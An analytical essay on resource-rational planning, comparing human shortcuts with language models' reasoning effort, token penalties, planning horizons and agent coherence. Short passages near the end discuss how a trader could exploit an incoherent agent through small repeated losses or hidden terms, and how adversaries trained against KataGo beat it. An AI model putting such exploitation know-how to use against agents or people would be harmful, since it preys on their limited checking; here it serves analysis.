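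Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content-moderation decisions, people took 31% longer over pairs of cases that contained the same slur, and six models wrote 51% to 306% more. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used invented words and found no general correspondence between models' token counts and people's response times, although one model, o4-mini, showed a positive link.

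Even a perfect match between models and people would not show that models spend effort rationally, because harder problems don't always merit more thought. A problem that is far too hard deserves little effort, since more thought won't solve it. Online chess players spend longer on positions where a deeper search is likely to improve the move, and comparing time spent with that likely improvement is closer to the right test. The token studies vary how hard a question is, but not how much a right answer is worth.

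### Strategies that change with the size of the problem

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) make the stronger claim that resource-rational behaviour emerges in models without any explicit penalty for computation. Their task resembles finding which two switches control a lamp. The model receives several trials, each listing which switches were on and whether the lamp lit, and the logical rule connecting the right pair to the lamp. It can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross out the pairs each one rules out.

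Elimination works better for some rules than for others. Suppose two of six switches control a lamp, which gives 15 possible pairs, and the lamp lights in a test with three switches on. If the lamp needs both of its switches on, only the 3 pairs among those three switches remain possible. If it needs exactly one of them on (the XOR rule), 9 pairs remain.

DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly tested pairs when there were very few switches and turned to elimination as the number grew. They made this change less often for XOR and its opposite, and the Qwen models hardly made it at all. Hu and colleagues read this as weighing the benefit of elimination against the effort it takes. The models did respond to the structure of the problem, but the study doesn't measure how demanding either strategy is for them. Elimination is thought to be demanding because human working memory is limited, whereas a model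 can look back at a list of pairs it has already written. Models trained only to be accurate might also favour elimination because it leads to fewer mistakes when there are many pairs.

### Too much thought and too little

Other studies find that models allocate their effort badly. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Xingyu Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models like OpenAI's o1 overthink, meaning they reason excessively about simple tasks. Yue Wang and colleagues described the opposite fault, underthinking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning too early. In their study, models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. A model can therefore write at length without thinking enough about any one idea, much as a chess player might glance at ten moves without working out any of them.

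These faults are compatible with the correlations. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens for an easy question that needs 50, and 5,000 for a hard one that needs 5,000. Its effort rises with difficulty, yet it wastes 95% of its tokens on the easy question. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes such waste from harmful overthinking, in which the extra reasoning makes the answer worse. Unlike waste, harmful overthinking is a mistake even if tokens are free.

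Models are also inconsistent when questions are combined. If a model writes 500 tokens for one question and 300 for another, it should need about 800 for the two together. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports on a test of ten models with 250 such pairs of mathematics problems. Most of the models wrote more for harder single questions, but none met this expectation on the pairs. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that presentation also matters, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning costing about three times as much when a choice came with a default option.

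### Training with a price on reasoning

If models waste effort because tokens are free, charging for tokens during training should help. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based such a charge on the value of computation. They score a chain of reasoning z for question x with correct answer y as

R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ · (number of tokens in z)

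The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the right answer, and γ is now the penalty per token. If γ is 0.01, reasoning that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gains log 4, or about 1.39, which justifies up to about 139 tokens. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 gains only about 0.12, which justifies about 12 tokens.

The model wrote four chains for each training question. The researchers kept those that scored above the average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. The questions covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared this method with STaR, a similar one that keeps chains leading to the right answer, whatever their length.

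| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 222.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | With a price on tokens | 50.1% | 170.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With a price on tokens | 63.5% | 146.2 |

The token penalty cut tokens by 23% and 32% with no loss of accuracy (the small gains are within the margin of error). It also widened the gap in length between answers to easy and hard questions, so the models had not just learned to be brief, which would have shortened all answers equally. The smaller model's chains were up to half as long on easy questions. The standard instruction-tuned versions of these models wrote longer chains and hardly adjusted their length to the question.

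These were small models that wrote a few hundred tokens, but later work applies the idea to longer reasoning. The model in *When2Think* (2026) learns both whether to reason and for how long. It reasoned on about 20% of the easiest problems in a mathematics test and over 70% of the hardest, while a standard reasoning model wrote an average of 1,199 tokens on the easiest ones. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) describes ROI-Reasoning, a method that gives a model one token allowance for a whole set of questions and trains it to decide which to solve and which to skip. This is closer to the human situation, where time spent on one problem cannot be spent on another.

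### Judging unfamiliar games

Deciding whether a game is worth playing is another way to ration effort. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the 121 tic-tac-toe variants they had also used to study people, and asked the models to predict each game's outcome and rate how much fun it would be.

Models that reasoned first generally agreed with people more than models that answered directly, but greater accuracy did not always bring closer agreement. For the 78 games where the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, GPT-5's predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in results, compared with 71% for o3 and 62% for people. Yet GPT-5 was less like the human novices than o3 was. Readable traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1 contained some simulated play, but more often the models drew analogies or tried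 to calculate the result. People's judgements, by contrast, fit a model of someone playing a few quick games in their head.

The models' effort was hard to predict. They generally used far fewer tokens to judge fun than to predict the outcome, although fun is a vaguer question and may depend on several others, including how balanced the game is. When judging fun, different models used more tokens on different games. Token counts had no measurable link to how many features distinguished a game from tic-tac-toe, and no strong link to how closely an answer matched perfect play or people's judgements.

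Collins and colleagues conclude that models need to adapt their computation better. The evidence is only suggestive, because an unusual game isn't necessarily difficult. If a rule change lets the first player win in two moves, the game differs from tic-tac-toe but takes little thought to judge. The study also has no human response times for comparison, so people's effort might look just as irregular.

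### Whether a missing cost explains the difference

Chen and colleagues propose that models write lookahead they don't use because, unlike people, they face no pressure to save effort. A person who imagines five moves and then ignores them has wasted effort and has a reason to stop doing it. Training that rewards only winning or correct answers doesn't penalize that waste, so useless passages can persist.

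Some evidence supports the part of this claim about people. In the clicking study that deducted a point per click, people almost always made the best move given the information they had revealed, although that information stayed on the screen.

The training experiments show that penalizing deliberation removes unnecessary text and makes a model's effort depend more on the question. This fits the proposal, but it doesn't follow that a penalty would make models plan like people. The easiest way for a model to avoid a penalty on unused lookahead is to stop writing it. A four-in-a-row model trained this way might keep its shallow evaluation, drop the deep lines and play exactly as before. Its deliberation would then match its decisions, but it would look no further ahead than a human novice.

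To plan more deeply, a model also has to benefit from doing so, which requires it to imagine future positions accurately and use their values to choose its first move. People seem to learn to do this with practice, as recognizing patterns gets easier. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding models for using deep lookahead as well as for the final result. An experiment could separate the two effects by training copies of one model with a penalty for each token, a reward for using lookahead, or both, and then repeating the deletion test on each copy.

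## Whether near-optimality explains the human shortcuts

The suggestion that language models write lookahead they don't use because generating text carries no penalty assumes that people plan as they do because thinking takes effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) made the general case for this assumption in *Resource-rational analysis*, arguing that many apparent errors in human thought may be the best use of limited time and mental capacity. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries and a response. Several of the commentators doubted that the theory explains human shortcuts, since it might have fit almost any shortcut.

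### Choosing the costs afterwards

Suppose someone declines to look beyond a large loss, although looking would gain them 30 pence on average. This is optimal if they dislike the effort of looking more than they would dislike losing 30 pence. A researcher who knows only about this one choice can always assume that they do, so the choice can't disprove the explanation.

This explanation can fail when the same person makes another choice. If they look beyond a small loss for an average gain of 15 pence, the effort must cost them less than 15 pence, and no single cost of effort fits both choices. The researcher could answer that looking past a large loss is especially unpleasant and give it a separate cost. That may be true, but the extra cost only redescribes the behaviour unless it also predicts something else.

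Resource-rational analysis lets researchers revise their assumptions about mental operations and the resources they use when a model doesn't match what people do. Lieder and Griffiths warn that careless adjustments can make irrational behaviour look rational. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev thinks this mistake is easy to make in most laboratory tasks. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities the experimenter tells them. They may be deciding optimally with a distorted sense of the probabilities, or deciding badly with a less distorted one.

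Adam Sanborn and colleagues describe three explanations of the same errors in judging probabilities, each based on a different mental limit. People might average the probabilities of separate events because averaging works better when there is mental noise. They might use a simpler representation to save capacity. Or they might imagine only a few examples because each one takes time. Each could be a sensible response to its limit, so we can't choose between them by assuming that people use their resources well.

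The best reply is to set a model's penalties for time and mental effort using one task, then use the same penalties to predict behavior on another. Lieder and Griffiths accept this standard. They want researchers to measure limits such as processing speed and memory capacity independently, and to judge any model with fitted penalties by whether it predicts phenomena it was not designed to capture. They cite work in which Andrew Howes and colleagues used each person's memory capacity, the penalty for mistakes and the time it took to look up a forgotten item to predict how many items that person would choose to memorize. But Lieder and Griffiths concede that such measurements remain difficult, which can make their models hard to falsify in practice.

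Callaway and colleagues only partly met this standard, because they tested each person's fitted cost on further rounds of the same task. A stricter test would fit each person's cost on one web and use it, without refitting, to predict how much they would click in a larger one.

Researchers can predict whether people will plan more or less without knowing exactly how much effort planning takes, and experiments could contradict those predictions. Kool and colleagues found that higher stakes increased planning where planning improved rewards, as predicted. Specific resource-rational models sometimes fail, however. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple perceptual choices, people gather more information than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

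Researchers also need to decide beforehand how close to the optimum counts as "near". The philosopher Matteo Colombo points out that without such a limit, nobody can say when a departure from the optimum is an error. The verdict can also depend on the measure. In the clicking study that deducted a point per click, people reached about 87% of the optimum on one measure and 70% on another.

In their response, Lieder and Griffiths say that optimality is a tool for finding good models, not a claim about the mind, and that a model's success shows that the tool is useful without showing that people are rational. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but near-optimality can explain human shortcuts only if people really are near-optimal.

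### Who does the optimizing

Deciding how much to think takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give that decision. A person who had to solve the metalevel problem of the clicking task before choosing a route would save no effort.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that a serious version of the theory must assume that people balance effort against results optimally. As evidence that people don't, they cite drunk drivers and people who have died while taking selfies. Lieder and Griffiths reply that nobody could strike the best balance every time, because finding the best way to make a decision is even more intractable than finding the best decision. A person who makes good use of limited resources will therefore sometimes act on impulse and sometimes think too long. A few blunders don't refute the theory, because it should be judged by how well people's way of thinking performs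 on average.

To stop the regress, Lieder and Griffiths propose that people never solve the optimization problem themselves. In their account, evolution, childhood development and learning have usually solved it already and left people with simple rules. They contrast this with the economist George Stigler's 1961 model, in which a shopper has to weigh the time spent comparing prices against the money saved. A person who already has a good rule only has to follow it.

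In simplified notation, they define the best strategy as

h* = argmaxₕ Σ_E P(E | i) · [ U(h, E) − C(h, E) ]

Here h is any strategy the brain can carry out, and P(E | i) is the probability of being in environment E given the information i that a person has from experience and evolution. U is the expected value of the result, and C is the expected cost of the mental effort.

Suppose that abandoning a path when it reaches a large loss always saves one unit of effort, but forfeits ten units whenever a larger gain lies beyond the loss. If that happens in 5% of everyday cases, the habit gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units on average. In an experiment where it happens half the time, the same habit loses four units on average.

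This answer stops the regress, but it leaves researchers free to choose which environment shaped the habit. Rahnev notes that a strict test would need a description of every environment that a person and their ancestors had faced. Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell add that if researchers can attribute any misfit to a strategy that evolved for different conditions, the theory can account for almost anything. Lieder and Griffiths themselves offer this kind of explanation when they suggest that human memory is better suited to navigation and social life than to ten-digit numbers. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require independent evidence about what earlier environments demanded.

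Evolution may also be unable to find the best strategy. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue that explaining good strategies by evolution only moves the intractable problem from thinking to evolution. If strategies differ in 100 yes-or-no features, for example, there are about 10³⁰ of them. If each person in a population of ten billion tried a new strategy in every generation, they would test only 10¹⁵ strategies in 100,000 generations, or about one in a million billion of the total. Natural selection does better than random trials because it builds on partial successes, but it can get stuck with a strategy that no small change would improve.

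Learning can also get stuck on a poor strategy. Kimele Persaud and colleagues imagine a child who adopts a narrow way of searching because their working memory is small. The child's memory later grows, but it isn't clear what would prompt them to look for a better strategy. So evolution and learning can explain why people have useful shortcuts, but they don't guarantee that those shortcuts are close to the best available. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation has limits and don't expect people's rules to be perfect. They add that when many strategies work about equally well, there is little pressure towards the best one.

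### Acting as if

Another defence is that people only act as if they were optimizing. In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage compared people to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion. On this view, an optimal model explains why people behave as they do but not how they do it, so it doesn't matter if nobody could carry out the model's calculations.

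*Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues (2018), rejects this defence. It examines the five most sensible interpretations of "as if" and concludes that none of them avoids the problem. Intractability is a property of the task, so if finding the best plan is intractable, no equation, habit or network of neurons can produce it in every case within a practical time. The billiard player can act as if he had solved the equations because the equations for a single shot are easy enough to solve.

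Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that saying people approximate the optimum with heuristics doesn't explain how they compute an intractable function, because a heuristic whose answers differ from that function's computes a different function. They recommend revising the theory of what people compute.

Approximation doesn't always make a problem easier. A thief who has five of a safe's six digits right still can't open it, so no nearly optimal plan is easier to find than the optimal one. In 2001 Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved that for several kinds of planning with hidden information, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan within a fixed proportion of the best, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong.

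Resource-rational models avoid part of this difficulty because they include only strategies that a brain could carry out, so the best of them is feasible by definition. But the difficulty returns on the assumption that people adopt the best feasible strategy in every new environment, because finding that strategy may be intractable.

The best reply is to make a narrower claim. Van Rooij and colleagues think rational explanations can meet the tractability requirement, for example by limiting a theory to problems in which some important quantity, such as the number of steps, stays small. The clicking experiments used problems of this kind, since the webs were small and people had some practice. They are evidence that people search such webs efficiently, but little evidence of how well people plan a career.

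### Rules that fit their environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have developed an alternative called ecological rationality, in which people have a collection of simple rules that each work because they suit a particular kind of environment. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without working out where the ball will land. Such a rule must work well enough to survive, but it need not have been compared with every other possible rule.

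A shortcut can also save effort without lowering the quality of decisions. A simple rule can do better than a more elaborate method even when thinking takes no effort, because the elaborate method may rely on poor information. In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that a planner with an inaccurate model of its environment can do better by looking less far ahead, since its errors build up the further ahead it plans.

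Lieder and Griffiths reply that their formula allows for this. A strategy that copes with uncertainty can produce better decisions with less effort, and the best strategy will usually be a simple rule. They see optimization as a way for researchers to discover such rules and predict when people will use them. In one application, a computer searched for the best strategies for choosing between gambles. It found a rule that nobody had described before, which considers only each gamble's payoff for the most likely outcome and chooses the first gamble where that payoff is high enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this rule specifically on the problems where it is the best strategy.

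That result supports optimization as a method of discovery, but it doesn't show that anything optimized the rule in people. The philosopher Armin Schulz asks why evolution should have produced a nearly optimal balance of accuracy and effort rather than rules that are just good enough. He thinks the answer requires a detailed account of the biological advantages and disadvantages, including the energy that efficient thinking saves.

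The two accounts often predict the same behaviour. Both can explain why people in the clicking experiments changed their search order when the large payoffs moved. They are easier to tell apart when the environment stays the same and the stakes change. Edward Vul and colleagues calculated in 2014 how many possible outcomes someone should imagine before choosing between two uncertain options. One is enough if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining an outcome, but the best number rises with the stakes.

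People's choices shift in roughly the predicted way. When little money is at stake, they tend to choose each option about as often as it pays off, and as the amount rises they increasingly stick to the better one. A single fixed rule wouldn't produce that change. People might switch between rules as the stakes rise, but the switch would then need an explanation, and an obvious one is that people weigh effort against benefit.

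### What would count against near-optimality

The resource-rational account would be very hard to defend if people kept using a shortcut after long practice and clear feedback, in a task where dropping it took little effort and earned them noticeably more. Practice and feedback matter because people facing an unfamiliar task may be applying a habit that works elsewhere. Researchers would also have to measure the effort separately, for example by checking whether the same people readily take the same mental step in other parts of the task.

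| Human behaviour | Practice and feedback | Effort of changing | Gain from changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a large loss | One session | Probably small, since people look past small losses | Considerable when the loss was 70 pence |
| Searching forwards when another order is better | Brief | The same click, but perhaps harder thinking | Small in most of the webs |
| Planning only somewhat more at higher stakes | Feedback after every choice | Not measured separately | Larger at high stakes |

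Pruning comes closest to a counterexample to near-optimality because people kept doing it when it lost them money, but they had little time to unlearn it in one session. The preference for searching forwards is weaker evidence against near-optimality, since people searched backwards when the payoffs gave them a good reason to. Stakes had a modest effect in the predicted direction, but nobody can say how large it should have been without a separate measure of effort.

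A longer version of the six-box task could be a better test. Participants would return for perhaps ten sessions in which large losses often led to larger gains, and after each round they would see what the best sequence would have earned. The researchers would use each person's willingness to look past small losses to predict how often that person should look past large ones. If pruning fell towards the predicted level, that would support the resource-rational account. If it didn't, a defender of the account could still say that ten sessions were too few, so the researchers should agree beforehand on how much practice is enough.

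## Whether machines should be expected to take the same shortcuts

Even if a longer experiment showed that people stop planning at large losses because looking further takes effort, it would still be an open question whether a machine should stop there too. One reason to think it should is that exact planning is intractable for machines as well as for people.

### From shared hardness to shared errors

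The argument is that brains and computers both have limited time and memory, so both must approximate and will sometimes depart from expected-utility maximization. On this view, machines should therefore depart from it in the ways that people do.

Results on the computational complexity of planning don't show that machines will take the same shortcuts as people, because they don't determine which errors a planner with limited time will make. Of two planners with the same time limit, one might examine every branch three steps deep, while the other follows a single promising line for thirty steps. The first would miss a reward five steps away, and the second would miss a good opening move outside the line it followed.

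The size of the error is also uncertain. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much an accurate planner loses by looking only a short way ahead. In the extreme case where actions bring different rewards but don't affect which state comes next, a planner that looks one step ahead loses nothing.

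Hardness does support the more modest prediction that extra computing power adds little search depth in a large tree. With 30 moves per position, a machine that examines a million times as many positions looks only about four moves further ahead, counting both players' moves, because 30⁴ is 810,000. Faster machines will therefore still have to cut their search short in games like chess. But a computer can solve most of the laboratory problems exactly, so intractability is no reason to expect it to take the shortcuts that people take there.

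### Three human limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, makes the case for expecting differences. He traces the distinctive features of human thought to three limits:

- **Time:** a person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience.
- **Computation:** a person has one brain, and its capacity is fixed.
- **Communication:** people can't copy what is in one brain into another.

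Machines can escape all three limits. GPT-3's training text contained more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to someone talking without a break for over 5,000 years. Engineers can add processors and copy what one system has learned into another.

Griffiths regards subgoals as a result of limited computation, not a necessary part of intelligence, since a planner with enough computing power could plan all the way to the final goal. His example is the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used computers to show that it can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers take around 50 because they work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorized sequences. This method takes more moves but can be explained in a short booklet.

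However, "enough computing power" can be a lot. At a million states a second, a program would need almost 600,000 years to trace every sequence in a 40-step route with three choices at each step. Seven well-placed subgoals would divide the route into eight pieces of five steps, each with 363 states to consider, for a total of 2,904. Some machines avoid tracing every sequence by keeping a list of the states they have already reached, but that stops working when there are too many states to list. So machines should need subgoals too, but only for longer problems than the ones that defeat people.

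Griffiths also accepts that some machines face the same limits as humans. A space probe must act alone on little power, with a slow connection to Earth, so he would expect it to resemble people in some ways. In his account, the resemblance depends on a system's constraints, which are different for a machine in a data centre and one on a distant moon.

### Comparing the shortcuts one by one

Each human shortcut has its own likely cause, so the case for expecting it in machines has to be made separately.

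| Shortcut | Cost that could produce it | Do machines bear it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a large loss | Effort of looking further, or an automatic aversion to losses | Looking further takes time, but no more after a loss than after a gain | People pruned even when it lost them money. Alpha-beta search skips only branches that can't change the choice |
| Subgoals and action chunks | Long searches and lapses of memory | Long searches yes, lapses much less in ordinary programs | People favour bottlenecks. Simulated planners also planned faster with stored routes to doorways |
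| Limited depth | Exponential growth of the tree, and errors in the planner's picture of the world | Yes, both | In four-in-a-row, estimates are 4 to 6 plies for people and, by a different method, 1.78 for the reasoning models of Chen and colleagues |
| Searching forwards | Difficulty of imagining a state without first imagining the way to it | Not if the program can look up any state directly | People searched forwards more than the optimal policy did. Language models trained to write paths backwards solved problems 20 steps deep |
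| Planning more at higher stakes | Effort, or time that has other uses | Only if someone puts a price on computation | Fivefold stakes increased people's planning where planning paid. A charge per token made two small language models fit the length of their reasoning more closely to the question |

Limited search depth is the shortcut machines should most be expected to share, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth for every planner that searches a tree. Forward search is the one they should least be expected to share, because it seems to come from how people represent the world.

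It is harder to say whether machines should be expected to share pruning, the human reflex to stop exploring a branch after a large loss. A program that weighs the benefit of each computation will also drop many branches after large losses, but only because those branches are then far behind. A machine that stopped more often at losses than when a branch was equally far behind for other reasons would be closer to the human reflex, though a language model could have learned that from human text.

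Machines and people can also arrive at similar strategies when neither is near a computational limit. In the switch-and-lamp task of Hu and colleagues, models moved from testing pairs to elimination as the number of switches grew. The researchers say the task has no known polynomial-time solution in general, but their worst-case estimate of the work is the number of trials multiplied by the square of the number of switches, which is polynomial. The largest version has 16 switches and therefore only 120 pairs to check, so intractability didn't cause the change of strategy. Models also used elimination slightly less when they had more trials to work with. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weigh effort against benefits, but the number of pairs and trials accounted for only a modest part of the variation in strategy.

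### When a shorter horizon is better

A planner with an inaccurate model of its environment can do better by looking less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can happen even when the planner has unlimited computing power.

For an invented example, let one action pay 5 points immediately, while ten other actions each lead to a distant prize of 12 points with probability 1/3. Each distant option is worth 4 points on average, so the planner should take the 5. But suppose it has tried each distant option only twice and treats the observed success rate as the true one. An option that succeeded once looks worth 6 points, and one that succeeded twice looks worth 12. At least one of the ten will have succeeded at least once in more than 99.9% of cases, so a planner that looks far ahead nearly always makes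 the wrong choice. A planner that considers only immediate rewards gets it right. (If the distant prizes really were worth more than 5 points on average, the far-sighted planner would do better.)

A planner that learns from a small sample can overfit, meaning it treats chance patterns in the sample as real. Looking further ahead gives it more ways to make this error. Jiang and colleagues express the horizon as a discount factor γ, which roughly corresponds to looking 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. They fix the rewards and count the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. When γ is 0, there is only one such policy (barring ties), because the planner takes the largest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually contains at least 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

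They then prove a limit on how much the planner can lose compared with the best policy. If γ_eval is the discount factor that defines the true value of a policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √[ log(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) / 2n ]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the planner has tried each action in each state, and |S|, |A| and |Π_γ| are the numbers of states, actions and policies that could be optimal. The first term is the loss from planning too short a distance ahead, and it falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. An intermediate horizon is therefore often best, and it should lengthen as the planner gathers more data.

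The limit is too loose to predict actual losses. When γ_eval is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the first term alone is 90 times the largest reward, and no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward in total. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. The true discount factor was 0.99, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about 100 steps. The planner did best on average with a much lower discount factor, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data.

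The same pattern appeared in a planner that knew the rules of its environment perfectly but could only sample possible futures. The planner always earned the most at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth grew as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

This is the best case for a shortcut that people and machines should share, but it applies only to planners that treat their estimates as correct. A planner that properly averaged over every model consistent with its experience would not have this reason to shorten its horizon. But that averaging is itself a planning problem with hidden information, which is generally intractable, so most planners will have to do without it.

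The best planning horizon also depends on how much the planner knows. A machine with a thousand times as much experience of a task as a person should usually look further ahead than the person, so the same principle predicts different behaviour in the two.

### Inconsistent choices that are worth making

Shortcuts affect a planner's coherence as well as how much it loses. An agent is coherent if a single utility function fits all its choices. Expected-utility theory is about choosing actions, while rational metareasoning, as Griffiths points out, is about choosing computations. An agent can therefore choose its computations perfectly and still act inconsistently.

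Suppose routes A, B and C are worth 10.00, 10.02 and 10.04 points, and comparing two routes exactly takes effort worth 0.1 points. An agent whose rough estimates can't separate the routes takes whichever is listed first. If the lists are A–B, B–C and C–A, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that no utility function over routes can fit. The agent is still better off than if it had compared the routes exactly, because the cycle loses only 0.04 points in total, while three exact comparisons would use up 0.3.

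These choices would be consistent again if each outcome included the effort of thinking and the order of the list. But if outcomes can include anything, some utility function will fit any behaviour, and calling the agent coherent no longer helps to predict what it will do.

### Many small losses

The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that someone can exploit them. A trader could offer the agent A for B, then C for A, then B for C, charging a small fee each time. After three trades, the agent has the route it started with and less money.

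Checking gives some protection. If checking a decision costs c, an agent that checks whenever more than c is at risk should never lose much more than c on a single decision. But small losses add up. If c is 0.1 points, the trader can charge 0.09 per swap without prompting a check, and the agent loses 90 points over a thousand swaps. In general, n small exploitations can take up to n times c from the agent.

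Even the limit on a single loss holds only if the agent knows how much is at risk before it checks, and a trader can hide a bad term in a harmless-looking offer. An agent that maximizes value net of computation also considers the expected loss, not the largest possible one. If an offer has a 1% chance of losing the agent 5 points, the expected loss is 0.05 points. The agent won't check the offer if checking uses up 0.1 points, so it will lose 5 points on an average of one in a hundred such offers.

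An agent that learns can stop the repeated losses. Suppose it keeps a running total of its losses and, once they reach 2 points, reviews the whole series of swaps, which uses another 2 points. It does so after 23 swaps, when it has lost 2.07 points in fees. If the agent then finds the pattern and refuses all further swaps, its total loss is 4.07 points instead of 90.

But a trader with a new trick can exploit the agent again, and the agent would lose about 41 points to ten different tricks. How exploitable it remains depends on whether new tricks are easier to invent than to detect. The developers of the Go program KataGo trained it against the ring attack, but researchers then trained new adversaries that still beat it in many games.

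Running many copies of a program can make a shortcut either more or less risky. If a million copies follow the same rule, a trader can take 0.09 points from each, or 90,000 in all, without any copy losing enough to prompt a review. But if the copies pool their records, a single review can protect all of them. People are less alike, so one trick won't work on everyone, but each person who falls for it may have to learn from it separately.

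### Whether coherence grows with capability

Some writers expect machines to become more coherent as they become more capable. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, and will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. His argument is limited to such systems, and he doesn't claim that they will plan perfectly.

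Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* defends a more careful version. It argues that incoherent behaviour is clearly worse than some alternative. Strong and general optimization should have removed any violation of coherence that people can easily predict, because finding it takes little computation. On this view, the remaining violations are ones that people can't predict in advance. This is compatible with intractability, because a highly optimized agent may still make errors that are too hard to find.

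KataGo is a difficult case for this view. It plays better than any human, yet a person learned to beat it repeatedly with one tactic. A defender could reply that its self-play training was strong but not general enough, since it rarely produced the ring positions. That is a fair reading of the condition, but it makes the prediction hard to apply, because observers may not know that the training was too narrow until someone finds the weakness.

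Critics doubt that the pressure towards coherence is so strong. *AI prediction case study 5* objects to Omohundro's use of the theorem that links utility functions to exploitability. Even if an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited, it doesn't follow directly that the agent will be driven to become a maximizer, since real agents can only be approximately rational. In the sums above, for example, an agent that can lose 4 points to a trader has no reason to spend 1,000 points removing every inconsistency.

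The forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further, arguing that neither humans nor other animals are strongly coherent, that deep learning seems unlikely to produce strong coherence, and that such coherence may be "anti-natural" to general intelligence. The evidence from animals is relevant but limited, because animals share the limits Griffiths describes.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something related. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next:

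error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. But a high score doesn't imply poor performance. With squared error, a model that answers each two-option question correctly 90% of the time scores 0.9.

This measure bears on shortcuts because a fixed habit tends to produce the same error each time. It differs from coherence in the sense of fitting a utility function. An agent that goes round the cycle of A, B and C in the same way every time has no variance, even though no utility function fits its choices.

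Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned longer. Those questions were harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although accuracy was similar.

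As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these networks got larger, they came closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

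These results suggest that more capable models do not automatically make more consistent errors. They also suggest that a fixed habit, such as stopping at every large loss, is often not the main cause when these models fail after long reasoning. The evidence is indirect, because none of the tasks involved planning through gains and losses, and a shortcut applied at random would also make errors vary. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

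Machines can also reduce variance by averaging several answers to the same question, which people mostly can't do. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Averaging works for questions, but a machine acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. Averaging also wouldn't remove a shortcut that every attempt shared.
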